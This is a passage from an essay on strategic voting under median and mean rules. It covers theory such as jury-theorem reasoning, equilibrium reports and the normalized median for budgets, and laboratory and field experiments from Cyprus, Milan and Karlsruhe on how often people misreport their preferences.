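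The essay adds that exaggeration by some voters could give others a reason to exaggerate. For example, once enough voters have moved the medians to 8.6 and 0.4, a Gore supporter who had no reason to exaggerate before can now raise Gore's median further by writing 9.

The essay is right that when there are only two candidates, a voter who cares only about who wins risks nothing by giving one the top grade and the other the bottom grade. But this may not do much harm. If everyone exaggerates, one median is at the top of the scale and the other at the bottom, so the grades no longer measure merit, but the candidate the majority prefers still wins. Exaggeration may also be slow to spread. The voters who feel most strongly are probably the first to exaggerate, but they often already grade one candidate above that candidate's median and the other below, so exaggerating moves neither median.

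With a third candidate, exaggerating becomes risky. A voter who likes A best and C least can give B a grade of 0 to help A, but if A would have lost anyway, this may let C beat B. To decide whether to exaggerate, these voters have to guess how others will vote, as they would under the mean.

### When honest grades go wrong

The essay also describes elections in which honest grading produces a result that hardly anyone wants. In one, which it credits to Rob Lanphier, there are 99 voters:

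| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 52 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 49 | 49 | 0 |

B wins by 51 to 50, although 98 of the 99 voters strongly prefer A. Any one of those 98 can reverse the result by misreporting a grade, which would benefit all 98. If a voter from the first group gives B a grade of 0, B's median falls to 0. If a voter from the last group gives A a grade of 100, A's median rises to 100.

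Voting honestly can even leave voters worse off than not voting. In another of the essay's examples, five voters give A grades of 9, 6, 5, 3 and 0 and B grades of 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0, so A wins with a median of 5 to B's 4. Then a couple arrives who both grade A 9 and B 7. Their honest ballots raise A's median to 6 but B's to 7, and B wins. A would have won if they had stayed at home, and would have won by 6 to 2 if they had both given B a 0.

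### Why a deciding vote carries information

Voters may also misreport when they all want the same thing. Suppose three members must decide whether to repair the clubhouse roof. All three want to repair it if it leaks and leave it alone if it doesn't, and they consider a needless repair as bad as an unrepaired leak. At first, they think a leak is as likely as not. Each then visits on a different day. A leaking roof shows damp on half of all visits, and a sound roof never does.

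A member who finds no damp should put the chance of a leak at one in three, so their honest vote is against the repair. But that vote changes the result only if the other two members disagree. If those two vote honestly, a disagreement means that one of them has found damp, which proves that the roof leaks. The member who found no damp should therefore vote for the repair.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority verdict becomes almost certain to be correct as the jury grows. As Louis and colleagues explain, the theorem assumes that jurors vote for the verdict they believe is correct, but David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks argued in 1996 that this is rarely rational, even for jurors who all want the right verdict.

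A vote affects the result only when it is pivotal, and if it is pivotal, the voter can infer something about what the others know. A voter should therefore consider what would be true if their vote decided the result, and choose the best vote for that case.

Strategic voting of this kind can help the whole group. If one member always votes for the repair while the other two vote according to what they saw on their visits, the club repairs the roof whenever either of those two finds damp. It then catches three quarters of leaks. If all three vote honestly, it catches only half, because at least two members must find damp. The club never repairs a sound roof under either approach. The first approach is a Nash equilibrium, but the members need to agree on who will ignore their own visit. If all three reason alike and always vote for the repair, they make no use of their visits.

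In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao describe a 1997 result by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that extends this advantage to large elections. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to choose correctly if people vote strategically, but not if they vote honestly. Schoenebeck and Tao doubt that ordinary voters could work out the strategy, which requires solving equations with complicated integrals. For votes between two options, they propose that the organizer ask people for their own answers and their predictions of others' answers, then do the calculation for them.

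### The best report for three inspectors

The same reasoning applies when a group estimates a number by taking the median. Suppose the three members now want to know how much of the roof is rotten. Each inspects a different third and finds that a share *s* of it is rotten. Theorists call this private information a *signal*. The three signals are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The true share for the whole roof is the average of the signals, and all three members want to minimize the expected squared difference between the outcome and that share.

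A member who has seen only their own third should assume that each of the others will find 0.5 on average. Their honest estimate for the whole roof is

(*s* + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = (*s* + 1) / 3.

With *s* = 0.9, this is 0.63.

But the report becomes the outcome only if it is the median. If members with higher signals always give higher reports, this means that one of the other signals is below *s* and the other is above it. A signal known to be between 0 and *s* is *s*/2 on average, and one known to be between *s* and 1 is (1 + *s*)/2 on average. The best estimate in that case is therefore

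(*s* + *s*/2 + (1 + *s*)/2) / 3 = (4*s* + 1) / 6.

With *s* = 0.9, the member should expect the other two signals to be around 0.45 and 0.95, and report 0.77 instead of the honest estimate of 0.63. A member with *s* = 0.1 should report 0.23 instead of 0.37, and one with *s* = 0.5 should report 0.5, which is also the honest estimate. The equilibrium report is always twice as far from 0.5 as the honest estimate.

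No member gains by departing from this formula. Suppose someone with a signal of 0.9 copies the report of a person whose signal is *t*. When this report is the median, the other two signals are on either side of *t*, so the best estimate of the true share is (0.9 + *t* + 0.5)/3. The report itself is (2*t* + 0.5)/3, which equals the best estimate only if *t* is 0.9 and is too low if *t* is smaller or too high if *t* is larger.

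This depends on the others using the formula too. If they report their honest estimates instead, their reports can only be between 0.33 and 0.67. A member with a signal of 0.9 would then do best to report 0.67 or more, because if a lower report of theirs became the median, they should expect the true share to be higher. Even a member with a signal of 0.6 should do this, because the true share will be 0.03 higher, on average, than any report of theirs that becomes the median. So members with private information need to guess how the others will vote, unlike members who know their own peak.

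Everyone wants the same thing, so the misreporting isn't selfish, and it makes the estimate more accurate. The median of honest estimates has an average squared error of 0.011, and the equilibrium reports exactly halve this. Honest estimates are too cautious because each member assumes the missing signals are 0.5. The median discards the other two reports, but the equilibrium formula recovers some of the lost information by using the fact that one of the other signals is above the median and one is below.

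### Partly shared goals

In many committees, members' goals overlap only partly. Grüner and Kiel (2001), in *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations*, study groups in which each member's information mainly affects their own preferred number but also affects everyone else's. One application is the council of the European Central Bank. A central banker knows most about conditions in their own region, but a boom or slump elsewhere also affects which interest rate suits that region.

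Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023), in *Voting with interdependent values*, restate the equilibrium report that Grüner and Kiel derived for the median in the 2004 version of their work. Each voter's peak is a weighted average of their own signal, with weight *w*, and the mean of the others' signals, with weight 1 − *w*. With an odd number of voters, independent signals and losses that grow with the square of the distance, a voter with signal *s* reports

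*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × (average signal below *s* + average signal above *s*) / 2.

The last part reflects the same inference as before, since half of the others' signals are below the median voter's and half are above. If *w* is 1, the others' signals don't matter and the voter reports their peak, as in a vote on club dues. With three voters and *w* = 1/3, the formula gives the roof inspectors' report. With *w* = 0.5 and signals spread evenly from 0 to 1, a voter with a signal of 0.9 should report 0.8, although their honest estimate of their own peak is 0.7.

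The weight may be quite low in practice. Gershkov and colleagues cite a study by Henry Chappell and colleagues of the twelve-member committee that sets US interest rates. It estimated that the chair's own view had a weight of only 0.15 to 0.20 in the chair's preferred policy, and the other members' views had the rest.

The gap between honest and strategic reports doesn't disappear in large groups, unlike the gain from misreporting under the averaged median. Suppose 101 people each inspect an equal part of a very large roof, and one of them finds that a share of 0.9 of their part is rotten. Their honest estimate for the whole roof is 0.504, because their part is a small fraction of it. Their equilibrium report is 0.702, because it assumes that their report is the median. In that case, 50 of the others must have found shares above 0.9, and the roof would be in much worse condition than anyone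 expected. This is so unlikely that the report will almost certainly not affect the outcome, and few people would bother to calculate the equilibrium report.

The organizer can save voters this work by asking for their signals instead of their conclusions. In the three-member case, the treasurer would ask each member what share of their own third is rotten, take the median answer *m*, and publish (4*m* + 1)/6. Gershkov and colleagues show that honest answers are then an equilibrium, with the same outcome as before. Honesty is not a weakly dominant strategy, though, because it is best only if the others are honest too. The treasurer also needs to know how likely the different signals are.

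### Whether the mean serves such groups better

The treasurer in this example would do better still to publish the mean of the signals, which is exactly the share of the roof that is rotten. No member could improve on this by misreporting while the others were honest. The possible combinations for the three inspectors compare as follows, with the typical error measured as the square root of the average squared error:

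| Rule | What each member reports | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Honest estimate for the whole roof, (*s* + 1)/3 | 0.105 |
| Median | Equilibrium report, (4*s* + 1)/6 | 0.075 |
| Mean | Honest estimate for the whole roof, (*s* + 1)/3 | 0.111 |
| Mean | The signal itself, *s* | 0 |

The mean is therefore perfect if members report the signals they saw, but slightly worse than the median if they report their estimates. Each honest estimate is an average of the member's own signal and two guesses of 0.5, so averaging the estimates gives a result too close to the middle. How the treasurer words the question matters more here than the choice between the mean and the median.

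The mean loses this advantage when members want different things. Suppose the three members vote on a fee between 0 and 1, with peaks that are independent and equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The average peak is the fee that minimizes the total of their squared distances from the outcome. Under the mean, a member who doesn't know the others' peaks should report three times their own minus 1, or the nearest end of the scale if this is out of range. The resulting fee typically misses the average peak by 0.111, compared with 0.105 under the median, where members report honestly.

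Grüner and Kiel compare the mean and the median at different degrees of interdependence. The degree matters because the mean can be exactly right when voters' goals are wholly shared, but does slightly worse than the median when their goals are wholly private, because voters exaggerate.

Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, also lets the organizer restrict the numbers that members may report. Rosar proves that if information is uniformly distributed and the organizer chooses the restriction well, the mean gives members a higher total satisfaction than the median, for any number of members and any degree of interdependence. In large groups, this also holds for a general class of other distributions.

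In the vote on the fee, the best range is 0.2 to 0.8. Members still exaggerate, and anyone whose peak is above 0.6 reports 0.8. But the typical miss falls from 0.111 to 0.067, well below the median's 0.105. The mean uses all three reports, and the limits keep exaggeration from distorting it much.

This is a serious argument for the mean, but to find the right limits, the treasurer must know how peaks are distributed, and the members must have correct expectations about each other's reports. The median requires neither when members know their own peaks. It also does better than the restricted mean when everyone agrees on an extreme number. If all three members want a fee of 0.9, the median gives them 0.9, and the restricted mean gives them 0.8.

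### Votes with an audience or a sequel

A voter may also care who sees their report, which can give them a reason to misreport if ballots are published but not if they are secret. With published ballots, the member who wants dues of 100 might write 60 to look moderate. If the others report 20, 30, 50 and 60, the median is 50 either way. If the club used the mean, the same change would lower dues from 52 to 44. Many voters can misreport in this way without affecting the median, so a published ballot may reveal little about what its author wants.

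Reports can also influence later decisions. Suppose the treasurer sets this year's dues at the median of the ballots and next year's at their mean. The member who wants 60 can report 100, which leaves this year's dues at 50 but raises next year's from 52 to 60. The median removes the incentive to exaggerate only if the ballots aren't used for anything else.

Early votes can also help a group by revealing information. Gershkov and colleagues describe a 2000 model by Thomas Piketty in which a large electorate votes twice, and people learn from the first vote what others think. Piketty concluded that electoral systems should make this kind of communication easy, for example by holding two rounds.

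Gershkov and colleagues design a procedure for doing this with several options arranged on a line, for voters who each have a low or high signal. The group first votes between the lowest and highest options, drops the loser, and announces the tally. It then votes between the two most extreme remaining options, and so on until one is left. In the first vote, everyone supports the extreme that matches their signal, so all the voters learn from the tally how many signals of each kind there are and can work out which option they prefer.

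A voter with a low signal gains nothing by voting for the high extreme to mislead the others. The others would overestimate the number of high signals and choose the same option or a higher one, when this voter wants a lower one. This assumes that voters give their own signal at least as much weight as anyone else's. The organizer must also announce the tally, not just the winner, or voters may not learn enough to choose well.

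When a signal varies by degree, like the share of rot in a third of a roof, a voter can exaggerate it as well as reverse it. Gershkov and colleagues prove that in this case, unless voters' goals are wholly shared or wholly private, no rule can always select the option that would beat every other in a majority vote if everyone knew all the signals.

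## Laboratory experiments

In a real vote, it is hard to know who is misreporting. A club member who writes 100 may want dues of 100, or may want 60 and exaggerate. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning each participant a peak and paying them more the closer the outcome is to it. They can then identify misreports by comparing each participant's report with the assigned peak.

Paying people this way also gives them single-peaked preferences, at least as far as money goes. So if an odd number of participants choose a number by taking the median, the proof that honesty is best applies in full. Participants who still misreport either haven't worked this out or have some reason not to care.

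### The mean, the trimmed mean and the median

Louis and colleagues tested their theory of trimming on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. A third of them voted under the mean, a third under the mean after dropping one report at each end, and a third under the median. In each round, the computer sorted the students into new groups of five and gave everyone a different "starting point" from 1 to 100. The group then chose a "destination" on the same scale, and each member scored 100 points minus the distance between the two. Each session ran for 80 rounds, except one median session that ended after 76 because of a technical problem.

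The students knew everyone's starting point, and for at least 20 seconds they could change their own vote while watching the others change theirs, so they did not have to guess what the others would do. The screen showed the destination and the payoffs that the current votes would produce. Voting closed at a random moment one to five seconds later, so saving a change for the end was risky.

The outcomes differed from the theoretical predictions by the following average distances:

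| Rule | Distance from the honest outcome | Distance from the strategic prediction | Distance from the median peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.45 | 4.63 | 16.95 |
| Mean after dropping one report at each end | 9.41 | 6.30 | 13.26 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The strategic prediction is the strong equilibrium, in which nearly everyone reports one end of the scale under the first two rules. Under those rules, outcomes were closer to this prediction than to the outcome honest voting would have produced. Louis and colleagues estimate that the typical outcome was a weighted average of the two, with 77 per cent of the weight on the strategic prediction. With trimming, the outcome was no closer to the honest one and, if anything, slightly further away.

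Under the median, the honest and strategic predictions are both the median peak, and the groups came within about two points of it.

The differences between the rules would probably be smaller in an ordinary committee. When the median peak is near the middle of the scale, all three rules lead to much the same strategic outcome, so Louis and colleagues chose sets of starting points for which the predictions differed. This was a sensible way to test the theory, but the averages therefore come from groups with unusually lopsided opinions.

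### Who misreported

A median outcome close to the median peak does not mean that everyone was honest. The average distance between a student's vote and their peak depended on where that peak ranked in the group:

| Rule | Median voter | Voters next to the median | Lowest and highest voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.98 | 22.49 | 18.68 |
| Mean after dropping one report at each end | 14.27 | 23.57 | 16.79 |
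| Median | 2.78 | 10.40 | 18.60 |

Under the median rule, the student with the median peak reported nearly honestly, but the students with the lowest and highest peaks misreported by as much as they did under the mean rule. Their misreports usually did not change the outcome, and Louis and colleagues suggest that these students voted somewhat at random because they had so little chance of influencing it.

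The display may have contributed to this pattern. A student with the median peak who typed the wrong number could see the destination move away from their starting point and correct the mistake, while a student at the edge of the group who did the same usually saw nothing change. The experiment therefore shows that people vote close to their peak when they can see that their vote affects the outcome, but voters in a sealed ballot don't get this feedback.

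Trimming modestly reduced the average misreport of the most extreme voters, from 18.68 to 16.79, in line with the theory. It had no clear effect on the voters next to the median.

### Voting without seeing the other votes

De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, gave participants much less information. Students at the University of Milano-Bicocca voted in groups of 21 on a scale from 0 to 20, without seeing each other's votes. Of the 252 students, 168 voted under the mean and 84 under the median. Each played 25 rounds. In the first five, they received a new peak every round and did not learn the outcome. In the next fifteen, they kept each peak for five rounds and learned the outcome after each vote. In the last five, their peak changed every round again, but they still learned the outcome.

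With 21 voters, the best report under the mean is almost always 0 or 20. Suppose a student's peak is 12 and they expect the others to average 10. The formula for the best report gives 21 × 12 − 200, or 52, so they should report 20. A peak of 11 leads to the same report.

Under the mean rule, about 44 per cent of votes were at the end of the scale nearer the voter's peak, and fewer than 9 per cent were honest. These figures exclude students with peaks of 0, 10 or 20, whose honest and strategic votes would be the same. Knowing how the peaks were distributed made almost no difference. The share of votes at the nearer end was 44.4 per cent among students who knew that each number from 0 to 20 was exactly one person's peak, and 44.0 per cent among those who did not.

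This suggests that people don't need good information about others to exaggerate under the mean, but many of them didn't think of it at first. In the rounds without feedback, only about a quarter of votes were at the nearer end. De Sinopoli and colleagues also asked these students to guess the average of the other votes. Many who expected it to be 10 still voted near 10, or even for the opposite end, although their guess implied that they should exaggerate.

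Among students who did not know the distribution of peaks, the share of strategic votes rose quickly with experience, from 30 per cent in the first two rounds with feedback to 51 per cent in the last two rounds before their peaks changed. The share dropped when they received new peaks, then rose again. At least in this group, some students had probably learned what worked for a particular peak without understanding the general principle.

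The students with the least to gain from exaggerating did so the most. Moving a report from 2 to 0 lowers the mean of 21 votes by about 0.1, while moving one from 9 to 0 lowers it by about 0.4. Yet when students knew the distribution, 58 per cent of votes from those whose preferred number was within three of an end of the scale were strategic, against 23 per cent from those within two of the centre. People near the ends may simply find it natural to vote for the extreme.

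Under the median, 19.6 per cent of votes were honest, about twice the share under the mean. This is still low for a rule under which honesty is never worse than any alternative, and the share did not increase with experience. De Sinopoli and colleagues conclude that honest voting was the most popular choice under the median, but that conclusion is hard to reconcile with their figures.

Many of the other votes fit a simple rule of thumb, which is to vote on the same side of the previous outcome as one's peak. In the three blocks in which students kept their peaks, between 48 and 61 per cent of votes fit this rule but were not exactly honest. Such a vote is usually harmless, but it can backfire if the next median is close to the voter's peak.

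Some students voted against their own interests. Each number from 0 to 20 was the peak of exactly one member of each group, so the honest median was always 10, but the actual outcomes moved above and below it. For the median of 21 votes to be 11 or more, at least eleven people must vote for 11 or more, and only ten people had peaks that high. So at least one person whose peak was 10 or less must have voted for 11 or more. Voting honestly could only have lowered the outcome or left it the same.

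### Two other experiments with a single number

An earlier experiment found milder exaggeration under the mean. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had participants vote on the quantity of a public good and implemented the mean of their votes. They wanted to settle a disagreement between theoretical models about how much people would exaggerate. Participants do not seem to have misrepresented their preferences strongly, and the outcome lay between the honest and strategic predictions. The outcomes under the mean in Cyprus also lay between the two, but much closer to the strategic prediction.

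In a 2014 doctoral thesis, V. Block compared the mean and the median. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, report that their results agree with Block's on one point. Under the median, many voters who were not pivotal submitted a dishonest report that served them as well as possible, even though an honest one would have served them equally well.

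Experiments in which a group chooses a single number have so far given fairly consistent results. People exaggerate when the outcome is the mean of the reports, and they exaggerate more after seeing a few outcomes. They are more honest when the outcome is the median, but mainly when their own report determines it.

### Why separate medians can break a budget

Puppe and Rollmann asked groups to choose several linked numbers, the shares of a budget. Testing several shares matters because a club is more likely to divide its money among several projects than between two.

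With two projects, dividing a budget by medians is the same as voting on a single number. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* gives the example of a volleyball team that divides €100 between balls and jerseys. Three players want to spend €25, €40 and €65 on balls, and therefore €75, €60 and €35 on jerseys. The medians are €40 for balls and €60 for jerseys, which add up to €100. With two projects and an odd number of voters, the medians always add up to the full budget, because each player's figure for jerseys is €100 minus their figure for balls.

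With three projects, the medians may not add up to the budget. Suppose one member of a three-person club wants to split a budget of 100 equally between the tennis court and the bar, another between the court and the library, and the third between the bar and the library. Each project then gets two votes for 50 and one for 0, so each median is 50, and the club would have to spend 150. If each member instead wants to give the whole budget to a different project, all three medians are 0, and the club would spend nothing.

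The *normalized median* deals with this by multiplying all the medians by the same factor so that they add up to the budget. If the medians add up to 150, the club multiplies each by 100/150, and each project gets 33.3. If all the medians are 0, no factor can make them add up to the budget, so the rule divides the money equally. The economist Klaus Nehring suggested this rule, and Puppe and Rollmann chose it for their experiment because it is simple.

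They begin with an example in which five voters propose the following budgets, restated here for the club's three projects:

| | Court | Bar | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Member B | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Member C | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Member D | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Member E | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Normalized median | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

The medians add up to only 80, so the treasurer multiplies each by 1.25.

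Other repairs would give different budgets. The treasurer could add the same amount to each median, which gives 16.7 for the court, 16.7 for the bar and 66.7 for the library. Or the club could settle the projects one at a time and give the last one whatever is left. Coming last would give the library 80 or the court 30, which is three times the court's median. The club could also choose the budget with the smallest total distance from the members' proposals, but several budgets tie, including any that gives the court and the bar between 10 and 20 each and the library the rest.

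### A profitable misreport that is hard to find

The normalized median is not strategy-proof. In the example, member A's honest report leads to a budget of 12.5, 12.5 and 75, but A wanted 20, 20 and 60. If A reports 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians for the court and the bar are still 10, but the median for the library falls to 30. The medians now add up to 50, so the treasurer doubles them, and A gets 20, 20 and 60.

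A's report determines the median for the library. Reporting less for the library lowers that median, and the treasurer then has more money to spread over all three projects in proportion. If A reports *t* for the library, and this remains the median, the library's share of the budget is

100 × *t* / (20 + *t*).

This equals 60 when *t* is 30. A can split the other 70 between the court and the bar in any way that gives each at least 10, because A's numbers for those projects then don't affect their medians.

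To make this calculation, A must know that the medians for the court and the bar are both 10. If they were both 20, an honest report of 60 would give the library 60, and a report of 30 would cut its share to 43. A must therefore guess or know how the others will vote, as under the mean, but the best report is much less obvious. Under the mean, someone who thinks a project is getting too little can ask for more, whereas here A must ask for half of what they want the library to get.

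If one member's proposal contains the median for every project, the medians add up to the budget without adjustment. That member gets exactly what they want, so they can't gain by misreporting. Puppe and Rollmann prove that the other members can't gain either, as long as everyone else is honest and each voter cares only about the total amount of money that would have to move between projects to reach their preferred budget.

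### How people voted on budgets

Puppe and Rollmann recruited 120 participants, mainly students, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in 2015. The participants worked in fixed groups of five to divide 100 units among three projects. Half the groups used the mean of the proposals and half used the normalized median. Each group voted eight times with each of three sets of peaks, or preferred allocations. Members knew only their own peaks in the first five votes and everyone's in the last three.

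The experiment used four sets of peaks. In two of them, including the example above, one voter could gain by misreporting under the normalized median if the others were honest. In the other two, one voter's proposal contained all the medians, so honest voting was an equilibrium. Puppe and Rollmann chose the sets so that the most natural equilibrium under the mean led to the same budget as the one under the normalized median. Differences in the results would therefore come from how people behaved under each rule.

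Under the mean, 6.18 per cent of proposals were honest. Excluding the one position in which the honest vote was also the equilibrium vote, the share of honest proposals fell from 21 per cent in the first round without information to 2 per cent in the fifth. About 36 per cent of proposals matched the equilibrium exactly, usually by giving everything to a single project.

People found this strategy less often when it was less intuitive. In one set of peaks, all five voters wanted the same project to get more than half the money, but in equilibrium two of them had to give everything to another project. Only 11 per cent of votes on this set matched the equilibrium, but 28 per cent were the best reply to the others' votes in the previous round. In a repeated vote, a voter can work out this reply from the last result instead of guessing, without knowing anyone else's peak. Multiplying the last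 average by five and subtracting their own last proposal gives the total of the other four, which is all the formula for the mean requires about the others.

Under the normalized median, 18.96 per cent of proposals were honest. This is three times the share under the mean and close to the 19.6 per cent that De Sinopoli and colleagues found for a single number.

As in Cyprus, the voters with the most influence on the result were the most honest. When participants knew each other's peaks, 41.67 per cent of proposals from pivotal voters were honest, compared with 18.98 per cent from other voters. The pivotal voters include those in member A's position, who could have gained by misreporting. Those who could not gain this way stayed closer to their peaks.

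Nobody in A's position, or in the equivalent position in the other set, made the exact misreport that would have given them their peak. That misreport would have earned A €2 in that round, compared with about 32 cents from an honest outcome. A smaller misreport in the same direction, of 30, 30 and 40, would have produced a budget of 16.7, 16.7 and 66.7 and earned A about 54 cents. Puppe and Rollmann counted only exact solutions, so some participants may have found a partial solution.

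This is weak evidence that the normalized median is safe from manipulation in general. The participants had full information, but they had only three rounds to find a rather unintuitive strategy and could not discuss it. A treasurer with a spreadsheet and last year's ballots could find it in minutes.

### Harmless and costly misreports

Fewer than a fifth of proposals were honest under the normalized median, but Puppe and Rollmann found that 59.72 per cent were best replies to honest voting by the others, meaning that no other proposal would have earned the voter more if the other four had been honest. The low share of honest proposals does not by itself show that strategy-proofness, or something close to it, is of little practical use, because it treats all misreports alike.

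Combining their figures gives a fuller picture of the votes under the normalized median:

| Proposal | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|
| Honest, and a best reply | 17.0% |
| Misreport, but still a best reply | 42.7% |
| Misreport, and not a best reply | 38.3% |
| Honest, when a misreport would have paid more | 2.0% |

Roughly half of the misreports were therefore harmless, at least if the other voters had been honest. Most of the rest would have left the voter worse off than an honest report. Some came from voters in A's position, who may have gained by misreporting, but not as much as they could have.

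The comparison with honest opponents is only a benchmark, because most of the opponents were not honest. A misreport that would have been harmless in an honest group may have hurt the participant in the actual one. Participants also may not have expected everyone else to be honest. Puppe and Rollmann point out that a participant who misreports while expecting everyone else to be honest has a rather strange view of the group.

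A popular theoretical assumption in economics is that people are *partially honest*, meaning that they tell the truth whenever doing so does not leave them worse off. If this were true, the table would contain no harmless misreports, but it contains many. Puppe and Rollmann regard their results as evidence against this assumption.

The honest share was 16 per cent when participants had no information about the others' peaks and 24 per cent when they did, a difference that was only weakly significant. The researchers had expected honesty to be equally common in both cases, or perhaps more common without information, because it is then the safe choice. In a questionnaire, some participants said that they had misreported to "irritate the others" when peaks were secret. These participants were not trying to maximize their earnings, so proofs about payoffs cannot predict what they will do.

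For someone deciding how to vote, the misreports that lose money matter more than the harmless ones. They show that people often earn less than they could under a rule that rewards honesty, probably because they exaggerate out of habit or don't realize that their vote could change the outcome. For an organizer, the main concern is how far all these misreports move the outcome.

### Whether bad equilibria appear in practice

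Misreports that are harmless individually can together form a bad equilibrium, as when all five members of the club report 100. Timothy Cason, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues studied this problem in *Secure implementation experiments* (2006). Rollmann quotes their warning that the additional equilibria of strategy-proof rules are "frequently socially undesirable".

One experiment compared two rules that use payments to make honesty a dominant strategy. The first, the pivotal mechanism, has many equilibria besides honest reporting. The second is a Groves–Clarke mechanism for voters with single-peaked preferences, and honest reporting is its only equilibrium. Participants chose the dominant strategy more often under the second mechanism, so making honesty a dominant strategy was not enough to get people to choose it. It seems to have helped that any misreport under the second mechanism leaves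 the person who makes it worse off.

The median resembles the pivotal mechanism in that a voter can often misreport without affecting the outcome. The low rates of honesty in Milan and Karlsruhe are what one would expect from the 2006 experiment. But they don't imply that groups will end up with outcomes nobody wants.

In the Karlsruhe experiment, when participants knew each other's peaks, 89 per cent of the budgets under the normalized median were efficient, compared with 65 per cent under the mean. When participants knew only their own peaks, the figures were 69 per cent for the normalized median and 73 per cent for the mean, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Puppe and Rollmann conclude that bad equilibria under the median play no role in practice. Their conclusion may be too strong for groups that have voted the same way for years, but five strangers have no obvious reason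 to settle on the same bad number.

Participants also earned more under the normalized median, an average of 39 cents per round compared with 33 under the mean. The advantage was larger when they knew each other's peaks, at 43 cents compared with 34. Part of the advantage comes from the payment formula, which favours the median because it pays far more for a budget that matches one person's peak exactly than for one that is fairly close to several, and the median often matches one voter's request exactly. But the total distance between the budget and the five peaks was also smaller under the normalized median, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

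A group can get a good outcome from a median even if most of its members misreport. In Cyprus, the lowest and highest voters were off by almost 19 points on average, but the outcome was only 2.3 points from the median peak. The outcome was less reliable in Milan, perhaps because voters couldn't see each other's votes or correct mistakes before the round ended.

### Repetition, stakes and students

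Participants in these experiments voted between 24 and 80 times in an hour or two, but a club may vote on its dues once a year. The first rounds may therefore be a better guide to how a club would vote than the averages over all rounds. In the first round without information in Karlsruhe, about 21 per cent of proposals were honest under the mean, compared with at least 24 per cent under the normalized median. The difference between the two rules grew much larger in later rounds, mainly because people learned to exaggerate under the mean. Honesty also declined under the normalized median, but by less.

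With repetition, people evidently learn to misreport under the mean but don't learn to report honestly under the median. This makes sense, because voters see that exaggerating helps them under the mean, while under the median they usually see that misreporting made no difference. More rounds would probably not change this.

The sums of money were small, so it is perhaps surprising that so many students exaggerated. In Cyprus, a student who shifted the outcome 10 points away from their peak lost about 12 cents if the computer picked that round for payment, and it picked only ten of the 80 rounds. In Milan, someone with a peak of 12 who reported 20 raised the mean by about 0.4 points, which was worth 6 cents if the round counted, and the chance of that was one in five.

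The stakes were higher in Karlsruhe, but only for voters close to getting what they wanted. Moving 5 of the 100 units to the wrong project cut such a voter's payment from €2 to 64 cents. For member D, whose peak was far from the honest outcome, moving another 5 units in the wrong direction would have cost about half a cent. Many misreports that count as costly may therefore have cost almost nothing. People who stand to gain or lose hundreds of euros might think harder about how to vote, which would probably make them exaggerate more under the mean. Under the median, larger stakes might make pivotal voters more honest, but would give voters no stronger reason to be honest when their reports don't affect the outcome.

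The participants were also unusually well prepared. Of the Milan students who voted under the mean rule, 86 per cent were studying economics and 38 per cent had taken a course in game theory. Those who had taken such a course exaggerated more. Ordinary club members might take longer to discover that exaggerating helps.

Ordinary members might also have more scruples than participants in an experiment, because a club member who writes 100 when they want 60 is misleading people they know. A participant who types 20 after the computer has assigned them a 12 is playing a game, and the instructions in Milan avoided mentioning voting. De Sinopoli and colleagues found that women exaggerated less than men under the mean, and suggest that women may be more reluctant to lie. If so, scruples could reduce exaggeration further when the lie is real. But club members may also care about the result in ways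 that a small payment cannot reproduce, which could make them more willing to exaggerate.

The Milan students' instructions explained how to find a median, with examples, but did not mention that nobody could gain by misreporting their preferred number, so the students had to work that out themselves. The low rate of honest voting therefore doesn't show how people would vote if a club explained this on the ballot paper.

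## Evidence from real votes and judging panels

Real voters care about the result, and some, such as sports judges and the banks that used to set LIBOR, have submitted numbers under the same rule for years. But outside the laboratory, only the voters know their own peaks, and those who have misled the group may mislead a researcher too. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the peaks, and their conclusions depend on how accurate it is.

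### A vote on a bike workshop and a garden

In July 2017, Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 students in Karlsruhe to vote on how to split real money between two campus projects, a bike repair workshop and a garden, that any student could use for free. They divided the students at random into 30 groups of 17, each with €100 to split. Half the groups used the mean of their votes and half used the median, averaging the two middle votes if an even number of members voted. The invitation explained the rule and made clear that nobody would be paid. Each student could vote once, online, without seeing the other votes, and then filled in a short questionnaire. In all, 140 students voted, 74 under the mean and 66 under the median.

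The students' preferred numbers are unknown, but because students were randomly assigned to the mean or the median, the two groups should have had similar preferences on average. If students under the mean exaggerated, their votes should have been closer to 0 and 100 than the votes under the median.

Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference between the rules in the level, spread or distribution of votes. The most common vote was to give the workshop everything. Many others split the money roughly 70–30 in favor of one project or the other, and only five students chose an equal split. About a fifth of the voters gave one project €99 or €100.

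This differs greatly from the same researchers' laboratory budget experiment, where only about 6 per cent of proposals under the mean were honest. A sample of 140 could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in the share of extreme votes, and the comparison can't detect exaggeration that is equally common under both rules. But a shift as large as the one in Cyprus, where most votes under the mean were at the ends of the scale, would have been hard to miss.

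Lack of practice may explain part of the gap, since laboratory participants exaggerated more after seeing a few outcomes. But it can't explain all of it, because most proposals under the mean rule in the Karlsruhe laboratory were dishonest even in the first round.

Puppe and Rollmann conclude that voting in the field seems to follow very different principles, and leave open what these are. The campus voters may have had no precise peak to exaggerate. A participant who earns more the closer the outcome is to 62 knows exactly what they want, but a student choosing between bicycles and vegetables may just write down a split that seems fair, and has nothing to gain personally by pushing the group further.

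### The students who admitted misreporting

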